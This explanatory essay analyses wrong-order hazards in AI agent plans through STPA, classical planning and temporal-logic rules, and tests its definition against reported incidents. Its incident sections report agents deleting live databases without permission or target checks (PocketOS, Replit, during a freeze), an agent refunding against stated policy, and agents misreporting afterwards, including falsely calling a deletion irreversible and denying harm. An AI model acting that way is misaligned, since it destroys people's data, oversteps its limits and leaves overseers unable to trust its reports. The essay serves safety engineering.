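# Wrong-order hazards in AI agent plans, and the transactional safeguards against them

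## How agents act in steps, and how safety engineers classify unsafe actions

A wrong-order hazard is a potential harm that comes from the order of a plan's steps and could be avoided by doing the same steps in another available order. Backing up a file and deleting it are both ordinary steps, but deleting it first leaves nothing to back up. Releasing a program before testing it and paying an invoice before checking who sent it are mistakes of the same kind. Database designers and software engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Their remedies include the transaction, a group of steps whose effects a system accepts together or not at all, and the compensating action, a new step that counteracts an effect others have already seen, as a refund counteracts a charge. With AI agents, a language model now chooses the order of the steps, often on systems that people depend on.

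### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, having software carry it out, and reading the result. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes the name of a function and its arguments, for example `delete_table("orders_old")`. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Each such action is a tool call, and the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results is its trace. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans and decides whether to call a tool in every round.

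In an ordinary script, the programmer fixes the order of the steps once, and the computer follows that order on every run. An agent instead chooses its next step after each result, so it can cope with problems that a script's author didn't foresee, such as a disk that fills up in the middle of a backup. But nothing guarantees that the agent will make the backup before the deletion unless somebody builds in a separate safeguard. The trace shows which came first only after both have happened.

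Some tool calls only read data, while others are state-changing steps, which alter something outside the agent, such as a file, a database or another person's inbox. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent with three tools: `list_events` reads the calendar, `update_event` changes an entry and `send_email` sends a message. They want every tool labelled by what it can do (read-only, write-only, read-write, execute). When they wrote, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, offered only minimal and optional annotations.

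A call labeled read-only can still lead to harm, depending on where it comes in the sequence. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent reads the calendar, moves the meeting, and reveals the reason in its email to coworkers. As one cautious fix, they consider forbidding `send_email` after `list_events`, since an email sent before the agent reads the calendar cannot reveal the calendar's contents. They generally see the risks of agents as coming less from single tool calls than from how calls combine.

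### A database migration in seven steps

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to change the structure of its orders database. Engineers call this a migration. Software copies the rows of an old table into a new one with a different layout, and the shop uses the new table from then on. A sensible plan has seven steps, each written here as a single tool call for simplicity.

1. Back up the database: `back_up("shop")`
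2. Restore the backup elsewhere to verify it: `restore_backup("scratch")`
3. Test the migration on a copy: `migrate("copy")`
4. Migrate the live database: `migrate("shop")`
5. Check the live result: `check_result("shop")`
6. Delete the old table: `delete_table("orders_old")`
7. Email customers that the change is complete: `send_email("customers")`

Step 2 is necessary because a backup that nobody has restored can turn out to be empty or damaged. Only step 5 reads data without changing anything. The first three steps change only things the shop can throw away afterwards: a backup file, a scratch database and a copy. Step 4 alters the database that customers are using, step 6 removes data, and step 7 sends a message that people will read and act on.

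A competent engineer might take any of these steps on an ordinary day, and a safeguard that checks each tool call alone would be unlikely to block any of them. But if the agent does step 6 before step 5, the shop may discover only after the old table is gone that the new one lacks some orders. The verified backup helps, but it doesn't include orders that came in after step 1. Some other rearrangements of the steps are harmless.

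### STPA and its four types of unsafe control action

Safety engineers had a vocabulary for such cases before language models existed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a system, ideally during its design. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method step by step. STPA starts from the premise that an accident can happen even when no component has failed.

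One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software should not have been running at that stage, but its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its requirements. On this account, the problem was that the software started at the wrong point in the sequence.

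An STPA analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the shop, one loss is that customers' orders disappear permanently. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst. One hazard here could be that some orders exist only in unchecked copies. If the copies happen to be good, the shop loses nothing and may never notice the hazard. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material while the wind is blowing away from people.

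The analyst then maps who controls what. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. In the migration the agent is the controller, the database is the process, a state-changing tool call is a control action, and its result is feedback. An unsafe control action is an action, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and hold that the list is provably complete. For step 6, the deletion of the old table, they come out like this:

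| Type | Example for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Not giving the action leads to a hazard | The agent never deletes the old table, and customers' addresses stay in a place that nobody maintains or guards. |
| Giving the action leads to a hazard | The agent deletes the old table although the live check has found orders missing from the new one. |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Wrong order: the agent deletes before it has checked the live result. Too early: it deletes at noon instead of at night, and the shop stalls at its busiest hour. Too late: it deletes after the date by which the shop had promised to erase the old records. |
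| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | Not applicable to a single delete command. If the agent removed rows in batches over an hour, it could stop halfway. |

The third row covers errors of both timing and order. The noon deletion can still do harm after all the right checks, and running it at a different time fixes that. Rescheduling doesn't help when the deletion comes before the check, because that order does harm at any hour.

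A complete entry in such a table names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context be the actual state, not what the controller believes it to be. This matters for language models because they can misread results. If an agent mistakes a failed check for a success and deletes the database table, it has still deleted without a successful check. The analyst considers the misreading in the method's last stage, when looking for causes.

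Before that stage, the analyst inverts each unsafe control action to get a constraint. "The agent deletes the old table before a check of the live result has succeeded" becomes "the agent must not delete the old table until a check of the live result has succeeded". This constraint is an ordering rule, which requires one step to succeed before another may start.

### Order and timing in published analyses of AI

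Several researchers have applied STPA to AI systems, and they treat the third type in different ways.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, with the danger that the agent smuggles out secret code. Its table puts timing and order in one column, "Wrong Timing/Order". The table gives examples for four control actions, and all four entries in that column are about delay. In one, the software around the agent requests a human audit too late, after a suspicious solution has already run. The fault there is running the solution before auditing it, since a request one second after execution is as useless for prevention as one the next day, and a slow audit would do no harm if execution waited for it.

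*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It mentions actions "out of order" when describing its method, but the column in its table is headed only "Too Early / Too Late". Of the seven control actions in the table, five belong to the company's engineers and safety staff. The other two, writing code and executing shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), belong to the agent. The column has two entries for writing code, and both are really about sequence. In one, the agent writes code before it has the complete task, and in the other, it writes code after an engineer has cancelled the task. The column has no entry for shell commands.

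This gap is surprising. A coding agent would use shell commands to delete files, release software or migrate a database, so their order ought to matter a great deal. The heading may not have caused the gap, since Carlucci and colleagues deliberately worked at a high level of abstraction and call their results exploratory. Their analysis later includes a related hazard, in which someone stops the agent between the destructive and constructive phases of an operation and the system ends up corrupted. They trace this scenario to the human's stop command, but an analyst concerned with order would also ask why the agent put the destructive phase first.

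*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) comes closest to separating wrong order from wrong timing. Its checklist has six items: an action can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper applies the checklist to data scientists who change the language model behind a small application that recommends hiking trails. It prints two unsafe actions, one premature and one delayed. The premature one is an upgrade without thorough analysis or confirmation. This is release before testing, a clear case of wrong order, but the paper labels it with a word for timing. Having a separate checklist item for sequence therefore doesn't guarantee that wrong-order actions will be listed under it.

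The habit goes back to the handbook, where the full heading includes "out of order" but a later summary of the types shortens it to "too early or too late". In one of the handbook's examples, a flight crew switches off the braking computer "too early", before automatic braking is complete. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon use the same short form in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), another application of STPA to AI systems. HAZOP, a more traditional method in which analysts work through a list of guide words, has separate words for timing and order. In Risky Thinking's *Guide Words*, EARLY and LATE refer to clock time, and BEFORE and AFTER refer to order.

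An analyst who treats order as part of timing can, in principle, still record every wrong-order action, because Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to include previous actions. For example, "The agent deletes the old table while the live result is unchecked" is a valid entry of the second type, whatever the third column is called.

But somebody has to think of it first. Analysts fill in these tables cell by cell, which is tiring. Wijayratne (2024), in *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain*, recalls from flight testing at Boeing that the step felt "grueling" each time. Analysts use the headings as prompts. Under "too early / too late" they look for a deadline, and since deleting a table has no obvious deadline, the cell can easily stay blank. Under "out of order" they check which other steps of the plan must already have succeeded. The two disguised order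 errors and the blank cell are what one would expect if the prompts matter, though three published tables are thin evidence about how analysts work in general.

The wording also determines the remedy. Suppose the shop's analyst writes that the agent might delete the old table "too early". The inverse is to wait, so the shop imposes a 24-hour delay. The agent waits a day and then deletes the table without checking anything. The delay has some value, because a customer might complain about a missing order in the meantime, but the shop is relying on luck to discover the problem. If the analyst had written "before the check has succeeded", the inverse would have been an ordering rule, which holds however long the check takes.

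Doshi and colleagues make this change of wording when they apply STPA to the calendar agent. They first state a requirement in terms of time: when the agent updates an event, it shall promptly notify the other attendees. To make the requirement enforceable, they turn it into a rule about tool calls, that every `update_event` must be directly followed by one `send_email` to each attendee. People can disagree about what counts as prompt, but a simple program can check the trace to see whether the emails came directly after the update.

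## What makes an order wrong

The order of two steps matters only if one of them needs something that the other provides or destroys. Classical AI planning, which builds programs that work out sequences of actions in advance, has a notation for this. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives every action of a box-pushing robot a name, preconditions and effects. To push a box from one place to another, for instance, the robot and the box must both be at the first place. The effects are a list of statements that become true and a list of statements that stop being true. When the robot drives from *a* to *b*, "the robot is at *b*" becomes true and "the robot is at *a*" stops being true. Anything on neither list stays as it was, so the program doesn't have to prove after every move that the untouched boxes haven't moved.

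The shop's migration fits the same notation.

| Step | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | | A backup exists | |
| 2. Restore the backup to verify it | A backup exists | The backup has passed verification | |
| 3. Test on a copy | | The migration has passed its test | |
| 4. Migrate the live database | The backup has passed verification, and the migration has passed its test | The shop runs on the new table | The shop runs on the old table |
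| 5. Check the live result | The shop runs on the new table | The live result has passed its check | |
| 6. Delete the old table | The live result has passed its check | | The old table exists |
| 7. Email customers | The live result has passed its check | Customers know of the change | |

Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 also need the old table itself, which exists at the start. (The live check compares the new table with the old one.)

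Here, a precondition is a condition that must hold when a step runs for the step to be *acceptable*. This differs slightly from its meaning for the robot. In STRIPS, an action can't be applied if its preconditions are false, but a database will delete the old table at any time, with or without a check. Some wrong orders fail harmlessly. For example, an agent that tries to restore a backup before making one gets an error message. The dangerous orders are those that the software carries out without an error.

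Later planning programs left the order of steps open wherever they could, an approach called partial-order planning. When one step supplies a condition that another needs, the program records a link between the two. A threat is a third step that would destroy the condition if it came between them. In the migration, deleting the old table threatens the live check, because the check needs both tables. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003) describes two ways to repair a threat by ordering, which are to put the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition or after the step that needs it. The old table has existed from the start, so no step can come before the condition is supplied, and the deletion must come after the check.

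A cruder check that only looked for gaps in the new table's order numbers wouldn't need the old table, so deleting the old table first wouldn't break the check. The deletion would still be premature, because its precondition is that the check has succeeded.

### The reordering test

A plan has a wrong-order hazard if it can lead to harm and the agent could have followed another order of the same steps, with the same tools and arguments, in which every step is acceptable when its turn comes. If no such order exists, the harm has another cause. In symbols, let *S* be the set of steps and *o* the agent's planned order. Then *o* is a wrong order if it can lead to harm and another available order of *S*, *o′*, avoids that harm.

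"The same steps" has to mean the steps in the plan, not those in the finished trace, and the test has to assume that an agent stops when a step fails. Suppose the migration has lost forty of the shop's orders, and the agent deletes the old table, then runs the check and discovers the gap. Swapping the two steps in the trace gives a failed check followed by a deletion, which leaves the shop no better off. If the plan puts the check first, the check fails and the agent stops before deleting the old table.

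An order is "available" only if the agent can follow it and still do its task. The calendar agent of Doshi and colleagues revealed a medical appointment in its email to coworkers. It would have had nothing to leak if it had sent the email before reading the calendar, but it couldn't have written a useful email without knowing which meeting would move. The case therefore fails the reordering test. The fault is in the text of the email, although a rule against emailing after reading looks like an ordering rule. Deadlines can also make an order unavailable. If the shop must erase its old records by midnight and the live check will run until morning, it has to change something other than the order.

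The reordering test has a precedent in formal work on causation. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) defines when a combination of events counts as the cause of an effect. It uses a separate "Order Condition" to determine whether the order of those events is part of the cause, and a combination can be a cause without meeting this condition. *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (2016) describes an ordering condition with the same purpose. The reordering test is narrower because it covers only orders that the agent could have followed.

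### Six safe orders out of 5,040

Seven steps can stand in 7! = 5,040 different orders. The preconditions in the table give six ordering rules:

- backup before verification
- verification before migration
- test before migration
- migration before the live check
- live check before deletion
- live check before the email

The backup, the verification and the test must therefore fill the first three places. The backup must come before the verification, but the test can come before, between or after them, which gives three possible orders. The live migration must be fourth and the live check fifth. The deletion and the email fill the last two places in either order, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 safe orders in total.

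An agent that shuffled its steps would produce a safe order about once in 840 attempts. Real agents don't choose orders at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often they would get the migration wrong, but it does show how tightly the rules constrain the order. In the plan as listed, the agent can swap the verification with the test, or the deletion with the email. Swapping any other two neighbouring steps breaks a rule.

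Omitting a single rule can permit many harmful orders. Suppose the shop's engineers forget to write down that the live check must come before the deletion. The other six steps still have three permitted orders, but the deletion can now go in any of seven positions, so 21 orders satisfy the remaining rules. Fifteen of them put the deletion before the live check, and in three the agent deletes the old table as its first step. None of the six rules directly links the backup to the deletion. The backup had to come first only because a chain of rules ran from it through the verification, the migration and the live check to the deletion, and the missing rule was the last in that chain.

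The rules also depend on how each step works. If the agent makes its test copy from the backup file instead of the live database, the backup must also come before the test, and only four safe orders remain.

### An ordering rule as a formula

Since the backup matters so much, a careful engineer might add a direct rule: no deletion until a verified backup exists. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds over the course of a sequence, expresses this in one short line:

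¬delete **W** verified

The sign ¬ means "not", and **W** is the "weak until" operator. The formula means that the agent does not delete the old table before a verified backup exists. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page for linear temporal logic, lists the same formula with different letters under "S precedes P".

A safety rule should use "weak until" rather than "strong until", so that an agent is allowed to stop. "*p* strong-until *q*" means that *q* eventually comes true and *p* holds until it does. "*p* weak-until *q*" is also satisfied if *q* never comes true, as long as *p* holds forever. Suppose the agent starts a backup, finds the disk full and gives up without deleting anything. This would break a strong-until rule, because no verified backup ever appeared, but it satisfies a weak-until rule.

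Rules of this kind are common in software engineering. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 formal requirements from at least 35 sources, in fields from avionics to databases, and found that 92% were instances of a small set of patterns. One is precedence, where one event can happen only after another has. They wanted to spare engineers from writing formulas from scratch, which can be hard. For example, the requirement that an elevator, once called to a floor, may arrive there at most twice before it opens its doors takes five nested "until" operators.

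The short formula, however, forbids nothing after the first verified backup. If the shop verified a backup last spring, the agent may delete a table today and another tomorrow without a new one. Dwyer and colleagues point out that a precedence rule doesn't pair each occurrence of the second event with its own occurrence of the first. An engineer who wants a fresh backup for every deletion has to write a stricter rule.

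"Verified" also has to mean that the restore succeeded, not just that the agent called the tool. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, build this requirement into the rules that their enforcement software applies to agents. In a customer service example, the agent may look up an order only after an identity lookup has returned the user who placed it, so a lookup that ended in "user not found" doesn't count.

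### Late checks, late backups and late permissions

Wrong orders do their damage in different ways, depending on what the late step was for.

Sometimes a check comes after the act it should inform. The agent deletes the old table before checking the new one, or releases a program before testing it. The result then comes too late to affect the decision to delete or release, though the shop can still use it to limit the damage, for example by restoring what it can from the backup.

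Preparing a means of recovery too late is worse. If the agent makes its first backup after deleting the old table, the backup runs without an error but doesn't contain the table. If the shop keeps only its latest backup, the new file may also replace an older one that still held the lost rows. Other preparations for undoing a step, such as recording a setting before changing it, also can't recover what is already lost if they come too late. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should abstain from acting when they are unsure, observes that an early irreversible action can determine which corrections remain possible later.

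In other cases the agent acts before it has permission. Kamath and colleagues report a test in which a simulated customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a digital camera. The agent's instructions were to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. Instead, it looked up the order and disclosed the details to someone it hadn't identified, although a guard system called DynaGuard was supervising it. If it had asked for proof of identity afterwards and the customer had turned out to be someone else, it would already have disclosed the details. (If it never asked at all, the fault was a missing step rather than a wrong order.) If a late check confirms the customer's identity, nobody has lost anything, but the order was still hazardous because the check could have failed.

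Permission resembles a check, and confirming somebody's identity is arguably both. The difference is clearest when a person has to approve an act. Suppose the shop's owner must approve the deletion of the old table. Her approval reveals nothing about the table, but it determines whether the deletion is acceptable.

### Faults that reordering cannot repair

A missing step is the fault most easily confused with a wrong order. Reordering a plan that has no backup step will not produce a backup. In Younes, when nothing yet supplies a step's precondition, a planner can connect that step to one already in the plan or add a new one. These two repairs help to distinguish the faults. The order is wrong if the plan already contains a suitable step that comes too late, and a step is missing if the planner has to add one.

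Published categories don't always separate misordered steps from missing ones. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks, sorts planning risks into nine types. One of them, "Inter-task Dependency & Ordering Hazards", covers agents that misorder subtasks or overlook dependencies between them. An agent that overlooks a dependency might take the necessary step too late or leave it out, so some cases of this type could fail the reordering test. A separate type covers adversaries who exploit timing gaps so that the agent acts on outdated information about its surroundings.

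A wrong target is easier to recognise. If the agent deletes `orders` when it should have deleted `orders_old`, the call is wrong wherever it appears in the plan. Another test by Kamath and colleagues involved a refund that would also be wrong at any point in the plan. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, but the retailer's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had this policy in its instructions and tried to send the money to PayPal anyway.

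Some combinations of steps are harmful in every order. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that queries a list of patients and a database of medications. Neither query is forbidden, but together they reveal restricted information, whichever comes first. *AgentHazard* (2026) is a benchmark of tasks whose steps look legitimate one by one but do harm in combination. Wrong-order hazards also arise from steps that look acceptable one by one, but changing the order can fix them. The shop can reorder its steps and still finish its migration, whereas preventing the medical disclosure requires blocking at least one of the two queries.

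Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose the agent backs up the database but never restores the backup to verify it, then migrates, checks and deletes the old table. These steps are in a sensible order, but one is missing, since no rearrangement of them would verify the backup. The plan still breaks the formula, because the agent deleted the old table without a verified backup. A plan can therefore break an ordering rule without having its steps in the wrong order. It breaks the formula whether verification comes too late or never happens, so someone has to look at the rest of the plan to tell which it was.

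Suppose the agent does try to restore the backup, but the restore fails and the agent carries on anyway. All seven steps are present and in the recommended order. The agent has again broken the rule, because the rule requires the restore to succeed. Again, reordering the steps wouldn't help, and the agent should have stopped when the restore failed.

For some pairs of steps, neither order is safe. Suppose the live migration has two steps, copying the rows and switching the website to the new table. If the agent switches first, customers see an empty order history. If it copies first, it misses any purchase made between the copy and the switch. The plan fails the reordering test and needs different steps, perhaps including a pause in sales. Conversely, an order that looks wrong can be fine because a step does more than its name suggests, as when a company releases a program to a few users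 to test it.

### The case against a separate category

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that order needs its own category. On this view, whether a step is acceptable depends on the state in which the agent takes it, and earlier steps matter only because they helped produce that state. If two histories lead to exactly the same state, the next step is equally safe or unsafe after both. Every order error is therefore a step taken in the wrong state, and a list of the wrong states would already cover it.

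STRIPS supports the argument because the outcome of an action in it depends on the current list of statements, not on how that list came about. A formal version of STPA supports it too. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) represents a hazardous control action as a set of four elements: the controller (*SC*), the type (*T*), the action (*CA*), and the context (*Co*), which is made up of variables and their values. The type can only be "provided" or "not provided", with no separate value for wrong timing or wrong order.

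Thomas shows how timing errors can be restated as actions taken in an unsafe context. "The space station's robotic arm captures the vehicle too early" becomes "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on". Engineers can then design a safeguard that blocks a capture while thrusters are firing. In a report with the same title for Sandia National Laboratories, Thomas (2012) applies the idea to a wrong order. In a table for automatic train doors, the "wrong timing or order" column has an entry for doors that open before the train has stopped or after it has started moving. The entry includes a remark that this is the same as "while train is in motion", which is already in another column.

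The same method can be applied to the migration. For the deletion, one variable is the backup (absent, unverified or verified) and another is the live result (not yet migrated, unchecked, checked and faulty, or checked and sound). In Thomas's procedure, a program generates every combination and engineers strike out the harmless ones. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 contexts, and deletion is acceptable only when the backup is verified and the result is checked and sound. The other eleven cover everything that can go wrong with the timing of the deletion in this simple model. They include the case where the check ran before the deletion but found a fault, which someone looking only at the order of the steps would miss.

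The sceptic is logically right, but reducing wrong orders to wrong states requires a broad definition of "state". When a backup comes too late, the physical state at the moment of deletion is different, because no backup exists. But a late check leaves the database the same as a timely one would have, because the live check only reads data. "Unchecked" describes what the shop has done and knows, and "not yet approved" describes what its owner has decided. To treat late checks and late permissions as wrong states, the analyst has to count such facts as part of the state, and they are largely a record of which steps have already happened.

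That record is often easier to get than the rest of the state. *AgentBoundary* (2026) models an agent as working from a history of its task, past actions and observations, while the full state of its surroundings stays partly hidden. A program that supervises the agent may have the same limited view, but it can check in the trace whether a successful restore came before the deletion, even without access to the database. Inspecting the final state may not be enough, because if the migration went well, the database ends up the same whether the agent checked before or after deleting. *SafeRelBench* (2026), a benchmark of 507 household tasks for robot-like agents, scores sequences of actions because an agent can skip a safety condition and still reach the goal.

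An engineer can check an order before the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on a complete plan before execution, checks on each action at run time and checks on the finished trace. Checking an ordering rule before execution takes only a list of the steps. The state in which the agent will delete the old table doesn't exist yet, so checking it would mean predicting it with a model of what every step does. But many agents plan as they go, so there may be no complete list to check.

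Traces also have weaknesses, because order can substitute for state only where the trace reliably records the relevant conditions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tool calls that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. If this happens to the deletion, the agent may run the live check believing that the old table still exists, and a trace of confirmed successes will show the check coming first. Some rules also depend on facts that no earlier call has revealed. In the refund case, Kamath and colleagues had their software query the retailer's records for the original payment method, because the history of calls might not contain it.

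The second reply to the sceptic is that a misplaced step and a missing step need different repairs. In one of the twelve contexts, "backup verified, live result unchecked", an agent can delete the table because its plan has the live check one step too late or because its plan has no live check. The state is the same in both cases, but in the first the engineer moves an existing step, while in the second somebody has to design a check and perhaps build a tool for it. A sceptic can correctly answer that this, too, is easy to work out by searching the plan for a step that would supply the missing condition, but that search is the same thing as the reordering test.

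Thomas showed that two types are formally enough, but still keeps the older ones. After the program has generated the contexts, analysts still go through them and ask whether an action could be hazardous if it came too early or too late. In a footnote, Thomas explains that keeping these classes explicit often helps analysts find more causes of accidents than leaving them implicit. This remark is based on experience, with no experiment behind it, and concerns "too early" and "too late" more than order itself.

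## Recorded incidents, tested against the definition

An incident report usually gives the outcome, such as a lost database, and perhaps the last command. The reordering test also requires knowing what the agent did before that command. A few published accounts give enough detail to attempt the test. Five of the six cases below involve agents, and the sixth is a human engineer's mistake.

| Incident | Main fault | Could another order of the same steps have avoided it? | Who describes the steps |
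|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Order | Probably yes | The owner |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Missing check, no permission, backups stored with the data | No | The founder, the hosting company and the agent |
| GitLab, January 2017 (human) | Wrong target, unverified backups | No | The company |
| Replit, July 2025 | No permission | No | The user; the company confirmed the deletion |
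| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Wrong target | No | The user, in a post since deleted |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A failed step that the agent took for a success | No | The user |

These cases are well known and somebody wrote down the steps, so one in six is no estimate of how common wrong orders are.

### DataTalks.Club: the right command at the wrong moment

Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), gives a timeline of how he lost the course platform DataTalks.Club. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file", and `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list.

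1. On the evening of 26 February, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new computer to set up another website. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build a second copy of infrastructure that already existed.
2. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. During the cleanup, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
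4. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one, and ran it.

The command removed the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. It also removed the automated snapshots.

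If the agent had swapped steps 4 and 5, the state file would have listed only what Terraform had created that evening, so `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates and left the courses intact. Unpacking the archive afterwards would have done no harm. The agent could have used that order, since it didn't need the archive to identify what Terraform had just created. The case therefore passes the reordering test, although this is an inference from Grigorev's timeline alone. Grigorev himself concludes instead that he should never have delegated such commands to an agent.

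In the clearest wrong-order case here, a rule based on the sceptic's description of the error as a wrong state would have been a better safeguard than an ordering rule. Nobody would have written the ordering rule in advance, because "Do not unpack the archive until the duplicates are gone" only makes sense to someone who already knows what went wrong. It would have been easier to require that the list of things to be destroyed contain nothing from the live system.

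Fortune (2026) attributed the incident to a different cause, a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That fits step 1, because Terraform would have built no duplicates to clean up if the old state file had been in place from the start. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classifies the incident as "wrong target". That is also correct, but the command had the wrong target only because the agent had unpacked the archive first.

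Grigorev got his data back after 24 hours, including a table of 1,943,200 rows, because Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. He had relied on automated backups without fully testing a restore. Now a program restores the latest backup every night and runs a query on it, much like step 2 of the shop's migration.

### PocketOS: a missing check and a backup in the wrong place

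PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database about 30 hours afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database.

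The agent deleted the volume without first verifying the target. The case fails the reordering test because, as far as anyone knows, the agent's plan contained no verification step that could have been moved before the deletion. The agent also lacked permission, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The main evidence that the agent checked nothing is its own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't verified this. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of an action can be plausible without matching what led to the action. Wang and colleagues set such explanations aside when they look for causes. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The evidence for the deletion itself is stronger, because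 Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account and prints the same delete command as Crane.

The backups make PocketOS a mixed case. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion removed both, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The backup came before the deletion, which is the correct order, but the deletion destroyed it. In the planning notation, "a backup exists" belongs on the list of statements that the deletion makes false.

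If a deletion also erases the disk that holds the backup, nothing can be restored, whichever step runs first. The rule from the shop's migration, that nothing is deleted until a verified backup exists, would still have allowed this deletion if someone had verified the backup that morning. The rule has to require a backup that will survive the deletion, which means changing where the backup step stores its copy.

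Abdelwahab's account qualifies Crane's. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and it later recovered all the data. The delete command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane couldn't have known this when he wrote, and on Saturday his customers still had people arriving to collect cars whose bookings had vanished. Crane also writes that every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, while conceding that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

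The effect of the deletion also depended on how the agent requested it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that a deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, whereas one through the dashboard can be undone for 48 hours. An analyst who wrote "delete the volume" in a plan would have had to know which kind of deletion it was. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

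People make this kind of mistake without any agent. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair the link between its main database server and a standby. According to GitLab's postmortem, he meant to empty the data directory on the standby but ran the command on the main server. He noticed within a second or two, but most of the roughly 300 gigabytes were already gone. His colleagues looked for the regular backups and found none, because the backup program had been failing and the warning emails had never arrived. They restored a copy that someone had happened to make about six hours earlier for another purpose, and GitLab lost the changes made since.

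As at PocketOS, someone deleted data without confirming the target, and the company learned only afterwards that its backups were unusable. The trace shows engineers checking the backups after the deletion, but they did so as part of the rescue. The plan that evening included no backup check, and the test applies to the plan, so the late check does not count as a wrong order.

### Replit: no permission in any order

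In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit. According to his posts, as reported by Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies after he had declared a freeze on all changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) presents the deletion as Lemkin's claim, but Wang and colleagues note that Replit's chief executive then confirmed it. Most of the other details come from Lemkin and his chat logs.

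The deletion was unacceptable at any point in the sequence because a freeze was in effect. The agent could have asked Lemkin first, but that would have added a step rather than changed the order. Tom's Hardware quotes logs in which the agent later admitted that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. "Panicked" explains little about a language model, but the freeze does mean that the agent lacked permission.

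The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. An owner who believes the agent might give up on data that is still recoverable. This is a good reason to check whether a step is reversible before an agent takes it, using a source other than the agent.

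Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident on an isolated computer to test one suspected cause, a database shared between development and the live site. In their version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. The application's tests start by recreating a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records in about half the sessions. In a control version, where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions.

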